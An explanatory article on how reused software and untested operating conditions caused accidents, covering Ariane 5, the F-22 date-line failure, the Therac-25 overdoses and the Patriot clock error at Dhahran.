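# Software reuse and untested operating conditions as causes of accidents in safety-critical systems

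## What software reuse, operating envelopes and redundancy mean

Software reuse means using existing code, an existing design or a trained model in a system, or for a purpose, other than its original one. It is common in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, rockets, medical machines and control networks, whose malfunctions can kill people or destroy expensive equipment. A program that has worked well for years can contribute to an accident if the new system runs longer or moves faster than the old one, or lacks protective hardware that the code relied on. In *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, Leveson and Weiss (2004) estimate that reuse and badly designed changes to software already in operation have together cost NASA, the European Space Agency and the US Air Force billions of dollars.

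A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its designers intend it to work: speeds, durations, locations, inputs and surrounding hardware. The verified envelope is the part of that range that someone has tested or analysed. It can be much smaller, and moving old software into a new system can easily create such a gap, because the software is then meant to work in conditions that nobody has yet tested or analysed.

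### Why engineers reuse software

Developers reuse software mostly to save money and time. A complex control system can take a decade to develop, and Leveson (1999), in a set of lecture notes titled *Reuse*, says people usually expect reuse to make development cheaper and faster, with the cost spread over every later user. The savings are less certain than they look. The same notes report a Siemens study of reusable chip designs (hardware, so only a rough guide to software) in which a reusable part took up to 50 percent longer to build than a single-use one. Documenting it took at least as much effort as designing it, and the extra work produced a net saving only after the fifth use. Leveson and Weiss report that at NASA's Goddard center, reuse reached about 70 percent in the next project and then fell so fast that the center never recovered the extra cost of writing reusable modules.

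Engineers also value a program's record, because code that has run for years has already exposed many of its defects and every rewrite risks new ones. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a review of five losses and near-losses in space, Leveson strongly criticizes careless reuse. She still calls the reluctance to change working software well founded, because people who change code they did not write often introduce errors.

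A program's safety record covers only the conditions in which it has run. Leveson argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. That is probably too strong as a general claim. If the new system gives the program the same inputs and uses its outputs in the same way, the old record surely counts for something, though how much is a statistical question. For conditions that the old system never met, Leveson's argument is hard to reject.

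### The same program in a faster train

Software does not wear out as brake pads and bearings do. Given the same input and the same internal state (the values already in the computer's memory), a program produces the same result on its millionth run as on its first. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program that has failed once on a particular input will therefore fail on it every time until someone removes the defect. When that input will next occur is uncertain and depends on the program's surroundings. In practice, software failures can look random because they may depend on things that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing at that moment. But when a program that worked in one system misbehaves in another, it does so because the conditions are different.

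Suppose a train's control program stores its speed in whole kilometres per hour in a single byte. A byte can hold the numbers 0 to 255, and in many programs a larger number wraps round, so that 256 becomes 0 and 257 becomes 1. The train's top speed is 160, so the stored speed never wraps round and nobody notices the limit. The program also unlocks the doors whenever the stored speed is below 5, to let passengers out at platforms.

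Now the manufacturer installs the same program in a train that can reach 300. At 256 the stored speed drops to 0 and the doors unlock, and they stay unlocked until the stored speed reaches 5, at 261. An engineer who tried the doors at 200 and 300 would find them locked both times.

The new train's operating envelope extends to 300, but its software has been verified only up to 160, apart from whatever evidence the two test runs provide. How soon the doors unlock in service depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or situation occurs in actual use. A railway that runs the train on a line with a limit of 250 might never see the problem, while one that cruises at 258 might see it on the first day. Their engineers would judge the software's reliability very differently, and both would be right about their own line. Littlewood makes the general point that a program's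 reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that in 2000 no modelling technique could use test results from one environment to predict how the program would perform in another.

### Faults, component failures and hazards

A fault is a defect in a design, program or part, and it may go unnoticed for years. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant until it produces an error and active from then on. An error is a wrong value somewhere in the system's state. The one-byte field could stay dormant for the whole working life of the slow train.

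Deciding what to call the fault takes some judgement, which Avižienis and colleagues allow for by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. One engineer will blame the byte, while another will answer that a byte was adequate at 160 and that the fault lies in the new train's specification, which did not include the figure of 300. The choice affects the remedy, because widening the field fixes only this variable, whereas correcting the specification might also prevent the same problem in others.

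A component failure is narrower. It occurs when a part stops doing what its specification says it should do, for example because a wire in the speed sensor breaks. No component fails on the fast train. The sensor correctly measures 258, the program stores the number as specified, and the lock opens on command. Yet the result is a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the surroundings. Nobody gets hurt unless someone leans on a door, but the hazard exists either way.

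Leveson found this pattern in most of the software-related accidents in the review. The components met their specifications, but their combined behaviour was disastrous. (Definitions of "failure" vary. For Avižienis and colleagues, a service also fails when its specification was inadequate, so they could say that the train failed although none of its components did.) Some standard tools of safety engineering are therefore poorly suited to such accidents. Fault trees, for example, trace an accident back through the part failures that could cause it. Analysts developed such methods to deal with random wear in hardware, and Leveson considers them not very effective against design errors.

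### Two computers, one program

The traditional protection against component failure is a spare. Two power supplies seldom burn out at the same time, so a system with two is much safer than a system with one. Designers often apply this idea to computers by installing two or more channels that run the same software, so that one can take over from another. This is called identical redundancy, and it works well when a chip burns out. It does not help on the fast train, because the second computer also receives 258 and stores 2. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several channels fail at once from a single shared cause.

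A backup computer may also never take over, because the switch often depends on the main computer going silent. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, sorted 55 serious software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all of them in aerospace, by how the software failed. It produced wrong output in 85 percent of them and stopped producing output in the rest. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped sending signals and trigger the switch to the backup, but it can't detect a wrong number that arrives on time and in the right format. The incidents are notable cases rather than a random sample, so the 85 percent is not a rate for software in general, but it suggests that a backup triggered only by silence protects against the smaller share of dangerous failures. Some designers instead install differently written programs for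 the same task, hoping that they will fail on different inputs. This approach is known as software diversity.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and motion. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch and served no purpose afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This was left over from Ariane 4's procedure for restarting an interrupted countdown.

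This function converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value overflowed. The developers had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left this one unprotected to limit the computer's workload, and because they believed the variable was physically limited or had a large margin.

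The computer detected the overflow and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup, identical in hardware and software, had done the same about 0.05 seconds earlier. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Both units were in working order when they shut down. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, for which shutting down and switching to the spare is sensible. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit used it. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem, and that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits of use.

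### The limits that old software can exceed

A list of such limits would have to cover more than the size of numbers. Real cases show at least six kinds:

- Numerical range: Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a value too large for a 16-bit integer that had been ample on Ariane 4.
- Running time: satellite-navigation receivers built for aircraft, which fly for minutes or hours, had design problems that surfaced only when engineers adapted them for much longer space flights, as Leveson and Weiss report.
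- Place: US F-22 fighters lost navigation in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007).
- Input rate: on the Alaris infusion pump, which delivers drugs to hospital patients, selecting two functions within one second set off an error and blocked further changes to the settings, as Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, describes.
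- Surrounding hardware: the software error behind deaths on the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine was harmless on the earlier Therac-20, which had interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action whatever the software commands.
- People's behaviour: a radiotherapy planning program from Multidata Systems miscalculated doses when staff drew the treatment area counterclockwise on the screen, and Prokop counts 15 deaths in that series of accidents.

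Only Ariane 5, the navigation receivers and the Therac machines involve reuse in the strict sense. For the fighters, the pump and the planning program, the software ran on the system it was written for, but in conditions nobody had tested. Both kinds of failure have the same mechanism, so a change of route or users deserves some of the suspicion that engineers reserve for a change of machine.

The F-22 incident happened on the aircraft's first overseas deployment, from Hawaii to the Japanese island of Okinawa. About a third of the way across, according to Time, the satellite positioning and communications links began to malfunction, and the pilots had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that several pilots tried restarting the system in flight, without success. Restarting clears a program's memory, but the same code then runs under the same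 conditions, so the fault can recur.

There is no public explanation of exactly how the date line upset the software. In that part of the Pacific, the calendar date changes by a day and the longitude flips from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. Time attributed the failure to the date, while Prokop places it at the 180th meridian, which would fit either explanation. The Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions only a software issue affecting navigation. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force declined to discuss specifics on security grounds. The location therefore rests on press reports and a later NASA publication, and any more detailed account is a guess. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a patch ready within 48 hours, and the fighters reached Okinawa about a week after the failed attempt. The quick repair suggests that the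 defect was not hard to find once somebody had flown there.

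## Therac-25: reused code in a machine without the old hardware interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. Its software had a fault that had been harmless on the older Therac-20. No government held an official investigation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, with little information about how the manufacturer had developed the software.

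### The machine and its two modes

The Therac-25 produces a beam of electrons. For tumours near the surface, the operator uses the electrons directly, at energies from 5 to 25 million electron volts, and magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, which need X-rays, the beam strikes a metal target that gives them off, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener makes them even across the treatment area. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times higher than electron mode.

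A rotating turntable carries the parts for both modes and moves the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, called the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp show the operator where the beam will fall, and the machine should produce no beam. If the machine produces its X-ray current while the target and flattener are out of the beam's path, the patient receives a beam far stronger than any treatment requires. Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to guard against this. On the Therac-25, the computer both turned the turntable and checked its position, using signals from three switches.

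### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

In the early 1970s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and the French company CGR built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays. The Therac-20, which could produce either X-rays or electrons, came next. Both were older CGR machines with a minicomputer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept the standard hardware interlocks.

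AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control from the start. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, beginning from the Therac-6 program, whose structure and some subroutines AECL carried over around 1976. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode, which the Therac-6 did not have. The company's quality assurance manager apparently learned of the Therac-20 routines only after the accidents. (In a retrospective, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that much of the software came from the Therac-20. The more detailed 1993 account makes the Therac-6 the main source.)

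The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and used software for many of the checks. The commercial version was ready in late 1982, and hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

### An edit within eight seconds

The Therac-25's computer switched rapidly between several tasks, which exchanged information through shared variables. Such a program can have a race condition, in which the result depends on which task gets to a variable first. One race condition caused the two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's description, which leaves some questions open:

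1. The operator types a prescription. The keyboard task stores the mode and energy in a two-byte variable, and sets a flag once the cursor reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen.
2. The data-entry routine reads one of the two bytes, looks up the beam settings for that mode and starts setting the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. During those 8 seconds a delay subroutine runs several times. It checks for edits only while a second flag shows that the magnets are being set, and it clears that flag at the end of its own first run. From then on it misses every edit.
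4. The operator notices a mistake, moves the cursor up, changes X-ray to electron and returns to the command line before the 8 seconds are over.
5. Another task reads the other byte of the variable and turns the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finishes with the magnets. The first flag shows that the cursor has reached the command line, so the program moves on to the next phase without looking up the new settings.

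The turntable was now in position for electrons while the beam settings were still those for X-rays. The software apparently did not check that the two matched. The screen showed the corrected prescription, so the operator had no reason to hesitate.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. Before the first installation, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL changed the program to let them copy values by pressing the return key. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and by then the operator had become fast at entering treatments. She often typed "x" by habit, since most treatments used X-rays, and then corrected it. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them to type faster.

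The machine also displayed the overdose as an underdose. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that each ion chamber on the turntable could measure radiation only within the range expected of its own beam. The excessive beam saturated the chamber, and the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The machine also displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain, and classed the event as a pause. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in the original version. Pauses were routine (one clinic had about 40 on some days), so the operator pressed the key. The patient was getting up from the table to find help when the second dose hit him.

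### A counter that rolled over to zero

The other known fault resembles the one-byte speed in the invented train. Before treatment, a setup routine ran repeatedly, often several hundred times, while it waited for the rest of the machine to be ready. Each pass added one to a one-byte variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

On every 256th pass, Class3 wrapped round to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 at Yakima, Washington, an operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient. Class3 was zero when he gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, so the program turned on the full beam with no target in place and no scanning. The mirror scattered the beam into the patient.

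AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed non-zero number in Class3 on each pass instead of adding one. The programmer needed only a yes-or-no value, and the counter provided it correctly on 255 of every 256 passes. Testers could have noticed the error only by giving the command on the one pass in 256 when the counter failed.

### Six overdoses

The table gives doses in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

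| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Improper scanning not possible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; surgery | Overdose not possible |
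| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Overdose not possible; perhaps an electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks | Software, once the hospital had reproduced the fault |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | Software, after a week of checking hardware |

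Only the last three accidents have an established cause. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the same fault probably caused the Hamilton overdose and the 1987 one, but Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can now determine which errors caused the first three accidents.

Soon after the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, gave AECL a good clue by asking whether the machine could run in electron mode without scanning to spread the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The patient sued in November 1985, yet AECL still told the Yakima hospital in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar injuries. According to the physicist at Tyler, AECL staff told him in March that they knew of no overexposures.

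AECL could not reproduce the malfunction at Hamilton, but it suspected a switch, redesigned that part and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The physicist at the Yakima hospital later wrote that the staff had ruled out a machine fault in the first burn there because of this claimed improvement.

The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic both asked for an independent device to verify the turntable's position. The regulator also wanted any dose-rate malfunction to stop treatment completely. AECL left out the independent device and kept the one-key restart, though it cut the number of restarts allowed from five to three.

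After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of corrections. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts nine months later when the last patient received his overdose. According to an AECL manager, the planned changes would have prevented that overdose. In February 1987 the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. Hospitals stopped routine use of the machine until August.

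### Blown fuses in Chicago

News of the Tyler accidents reached hospitals that used the Therac-20, and Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, tried to reproduce the fault on his machine. At first he failed. But he had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began training at the centre, sometimes three times a week, and then not for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. He experimented and found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and that the Tyler fault was responsible.

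The Therac-20's protective circuits would not let the beam turn on, so no patient was in danger. The software fault had produced errors regularly since the centre acquired the machine, but the only sign of it was electrical. The fault appeared mainly when the operational profile changed, as students replaced staff who had settled into habits. A hospital with only experienced operators could have reported years of good service from the same code, which is a reason to be cautious when engineers offer service history as evidence.

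Borger's discovery is the clearest support for counting surrounding hardware as part of a program's operating envelope. On Ariane 5 the input was new, and comparing its trajectory with Ariane 4's would have revealed the difference. Comparing inputs would have revealed much less about the Therac machines, because an operator could make the same edits on both. The important difference was that the Therac-20 had a separate circuit to keep a wrong combination of settings from harming a patient, and the Therac-25 did not. The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected the code and the circuit together.

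A race condition is a defect on any machine, and AECL should have removed it, but AECL did not know about it, partly because the Therac-20's hardware had kept the consequences so mild. Removing an interlock exposes any faults it has been containing, including unknown ones. Engineers who remove one therefore need to verify the software again for the new machine, even if the code is unchanged.

### The fault tree

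AECL performed a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They also noted that software does not wear out. The only computer errors they considered were those caused by broken hardware or by random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise and alpha particles, which can change a value in memory.

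In its fault tree, the manufacturer, AECL, gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either. Huff and Brown (2004), in *Integrating Ethics Into a Computing Curriculum*, suggest that the numbers came from rates of random error or from reliability data for that model of computer. Leveson and Turner quote them without a unit. If the second was a probability per treatment, it meant one wrong mode in 250 million treatments. In the *Medical Devices* appendix of her 1995 book *Safeware*, Leveson estimates that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. That is a good reliability record, but it implies a failure rate thousands of times higher than one in 250 million.

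The fault tree properly included a figure for random memory errors, which do occur, but it left out design errors. A reader who saw "computer selects wrong mode" with a tiny probability beside it would naturally take that figure to cover every way the computer could select the wrong mode. At Tyler, a design error caused almost exactly that failure.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes a new analysis that AECL commissioned after the accidents. AECL now assigned software events a general failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or roughly one failure in 14 months of continuous running. This figure was based on the machine's history and was far more cautious than before. Leveson and Turner still object to using a single rate for every kind of software error, which they compare to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The more useful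 part was probably an outside consultant's inspection of the code. It could not provide high confidence in the routines for scanning and energy selection, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

Leveson's objection in the 2017 retrospective goes further. She has helped investigate accidents or read reports on software-related ones for 30 years, and she writes that in every case someone had used a probabilistic assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bans probabilities and accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. Submarines and other Navy practices also changed over that time, so this striking record can't show how much the ban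 contributed. Her list of accidents also has a selection bias, because an analysis that correctly judges a danger to be remote rarely leads to an investigation.

### How much did reuse matter?

People often cite the Therac-25 as an accident caused by software reuse. The Tyler fault supports this view, since it was also in the Therac-20, from which AECL had borrowed routines. Reuse also seems to have made everyone less cautious. Huff and Brown say the fault tree neglected design errors because the inherited code had been in service for years without detectable errors. They add that reuse helped AECL win US approval through a route for products equivalent to one already on the market, and about 94 percent of medical devices took that route in 1984. The company thus avoided the more rigorous testing required of new kinds of device, although it had moved much of the protection from hardware into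 software. Huff and Brown's explanation of the analysts' reasoning is plausible, but the assumptions that Leveson and Turner quote refer to testing and field use and do not name the earlier machines.

The contributing factors that Leveson and Turner list are poor management and follow-up of incidents, overconfidence in software together with the removal of interlocks, weak software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments. They leave reuse off this list but discuss it separately as a lesson, and suggest that features inherited from the Therac-6 may explain some of the Therac-25's awkward design. Reuse is one of nine headings in the 2017 retrospective, where Leveson criticizes the overconfidence in reuse that she considers still rampant.

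New code would probably not have been much safer if the same company had written it in the same way. The task scheduler, which AECL wrote specifically for the Therac-25, had no proper means of keeping tasks from interfering with one another. Leveson and Turner do not report the counter fault in any earlier machine. AECL produced little documentation and did little testing of the software in isolation. Its quality assurance manager cited 2,700 hours of testing, but when users questioned him, he explained that he meant hours of use.

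How harshly to judge the programming is less clear. Huff and Brown note that methods for preventing race conditions existed by the mid-1970s but were hard to understand, and that the computer lacked the special instruction that would have made prevention easy. In their summary of the paper, they call it anachronistic to blame the programmers for the race condition. According to the paper itself, however, people writing such a system had a responsibility to know about the problem. If even a competent programmer of the time could easily have missed it, the case for keeping the interlocks is stronger.

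The Therac-20 provides the best evidence about the interlocks because it comes close to a controlled comparison. It had the same fault, but with its protective circuits in place, the fault blew fuses instead of overdosing patients. Keeping equivalent circuits in the Therac-25 would therefore very likely have saved both patients at Tyler, whether or not AECL reused any code.

A faster response would also have helped, though more in some cases than in others. The independent turntable check that the Canadians requested in 1985 would probably have stopped the beam at Yakima in 1987, when the turntable was in the wrong position. It might have done nothing at Tyler, where the turntable was where the operator wanted it but the beam settings were wrong. Ending the one-key restart, the regulator's other request, would probably have spared the first Tyler patient his second dose. A serious investigation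 of Still's question in June 1985 might have found the race condition before anyone in Tyler was hurt. Two clinics also reported a "cursor up" problem to AECL during 1985. AECL believed it had fixed the problem, but nobody can say whether it was the same fault.

One fault probably reached the new machine through reused code, and reuse was part of why AECL trusted the software. The missing interlocks made that fault lethal, and more people were injured because the response was slow. AECL eventually refitted the machines with independent hardware protection and made more than 20 software changes. Huff and Brown report no further accidents with the refitted machines, but AECL changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the interlocks.

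## The Patriot battery at Dhahran: old software run for longer against faster targets

The Therac-25 accidents happened after a company moved software into a new machine, whereas the US Army used largely the same Patriot air defence system for a different job. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a US Army barracks, killing 28 Americans and injuring about 100 more. The main account of the failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for the US Congress.

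### From a few hours to more than 100

Patriot was originally designed for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. A battery was supposed to operate at one site for only a few hours and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities. Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running continuously for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived at Mach 5 or more.

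The Army knew about the change in speed and had prepared for it. Patriot could shoot down only aircraft when it entered service in 1985, according to an Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*. By 1988 it had new software for tracking certain Soviet ballistic missiles. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, puts the speed of those missiles at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. Iraq's modified Scud, the Al-Hussein, reached 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, and in August 1990 Patriot could not engage it. The Army and its main contractor changed the software in less than a week. GAO counts six software modifications during the conflict.

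Nobody seems to have done similar work on running time. Target speed is an obvious thing to specify for an air defence system. Running time was limited to a few hours only because the batteries were expected to move often, and once they stayed in place, nothing else limited it. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that GAO's report never mentions a maximum running time in the system's requirements. If there was none, engineers could have compared the new use with the requirements line by line and still missed the problem. (The generator controllers on the Boeing 787 also turned out to have an unnoticed running-time limit.) The Patriot project office had run an endurance test by September 1991, but GAO mentions none from before the attack.

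### How the radar knows where to look

Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The system then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and continues tracking it.

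If nothing appears there, the system treats the first detection as a false alarm. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on reports in *Aviation Week*, says that Alpha Battery's crew were expecting the missile but saw no target on their screens. Another unit had tracked it as it passed on its way to Dhahran.

The prediction needs accurate timing because a Scud travels about 2 kilometres every second. An error of a tenth of a second puts the gate 200 metres out of place.

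### A third of a second in 100 hours

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, and stored the count as a whole number. To convert the count into seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with the group 0011 repeating for ever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. In a 1992 article, the computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, showed that the errors GAO reported fit a value cut off after 23 binary places:

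- The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046.
- Each tick of the clock therefore lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.0000000954.
- In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times.
- The total loss is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.3433 seconds.

The error in metres depends on the target's speed. The text of GAO's report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second). The table compares the errors at that speed and at 2,000 metres per second with the distances in the report's appendix.

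| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at 1,676 m/s | Shift at 2,000 m/s | Shift in GAO's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 6 m | 7 m | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 46 m | 55 m | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 115 m | 137 m | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 276 m | 330 m | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 414 m | 494 m | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 576 m | 687 m | 687 m |

The calculated clock errors match the appendix to all four decimal places. The appendix misstates the computer's time after 100 hours as 359,999.6667 seconds; subtracting the listed error of 0.3433 from 360,000 gives 359,999.6567. The distances match only at 2,000 metres per second, so the appendix evidently uses a higher speed than the text. The higher speed is probably better, because Davis gives a range of about 1,980 to 2,195 metres per second for the Al-Hussein, whereas the text's 3,750 miles per hour falls within his range for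 the slower Soviet missile.

At either speed, the radar was searching in the wrong place. Project officials told GAO that Patriot will not track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, or 137 metres, which happens after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery's gate had shifted about five times as far. An aircraft at Mach 2 covers only 670 metres per second, so the same clock error would take about 60 hours to put it outside a gate of that size. On this account, the fault had been in the software from the beginning but lay dormant until Patriot was run for longer against faster targets.

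### Errors that used to cancel

Skeel saw that this explanation could not be complete. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the time since the system started should not matter. Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours of running. With the shortened value of one tenth, the program would convert their times to 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567. Both are wrong by a third of a second, but the difference between them is wrong by only about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres.

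Skeel found out why the errors had stopped cancelling. The program was about 20 years old, and programmers had modified it several times to deal with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the subroutine in all of them. As a result, the computer subtracted a time converted by the old method from one converted by the new method. In the example, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds instead of 1, so the prediction would include the clock's whole accumulated error.

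If Skeel is right, an attempt to improve the old software's accuracy created the problem. The old conversion was slightly wrong everywhere, which did almost no harm, and replacing it everywhere would also have been safe. The danger came from replacing it in only some places, because the program relied on both times having the same error. People who modify old code can easily break a dependency like this, especially if nobody has written it down. A short test would not have revealed much, since the gate moves only 7 metres in the first hour.

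Skeel does not say who told him about the subroutine, and GAO does not mention it, although its staff examined the assembly-language programs for tracking. But Skeel's version is probably correct, because it explains something that GAO's leaves unclear. Ladkin reports that Martyn Thomas, a member of a system safety mailing list, asked in a later discussion why anyone would need 100 hours of clock time to work out how far away a missile is. In Skeel's version, the program uses two clock times only to find the interval between them, which is reasonable.

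The incomplete change must have come in a modification made before the Army's repair, perhaps during the hurried work of August 1990. Saǧlam describes it as part of an attempt to repair the fault that caused the failure at Dhahran, but Israeli data had shown the gate shifting before the Army released its repair, and the repair had not reached Dhahran by the time of the attack.

### Two weeks of warning

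On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office in Alabama received data from Israel showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of continuous running. The Israelis had collected the data with portable recorders attached to their Patriots. US commanders had decided not to use the recorders because they feared the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown.

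According to GAO, Army officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking, although the calculation is short. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift after 8 hours becomes 50 percent after 20 hours.

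On 21 February the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that a software change was on its way, but did not say how long was too long. A crew whose system had been on for two days could not have known from this warning that their radar was already useless against Scuds. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have corrected the shift by resetting the clock to zero. The officials could have asked the crews how long they ran their systems, but instead presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and so saw no need for more detailed guidance.

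The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, says operators in the field received no alert bulletins because technicians considered the problem minor. This seems to contradict GAO's account of the message, but the message was probably real, since GAO investigated later and interviewed the project office. It may have been too vague for anyone to count as an alert.

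The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. According to Saǧlam, the tapes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but did not have the highest delivery priority. The Seattle Times also reports that the software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Faster delivery might have prevented the failure, but so might a message telling crews to restart the system every few hours, which needed no transport and could have been sent from 11 February.

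### Doubts about the cause and the intercept

Alpha Battery had no data recorder running, so there is no direct record of what its computer did that evening. Army investigators concluded that nobody would ever know the exact cause, but that a software fault was the most likely one. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* lists earlier explanations, including a senior officer's statement that the Scud had started to tumble and no longer fitted the parameters for an attack. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an online summary of an *Aviation Week* article, reports a retired Army officer's view that the missile was flying faster than the software's limits allowed. At that point, tests had not recreated the failure.

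GAO later checked the machine instructions and repeated the key calculations. The error was five times the size needed to lose the target, which is enough to explain the failure on its own. A tumbling or unusually fast missile could also have contributed, but the clock is by far the best-supported cause.

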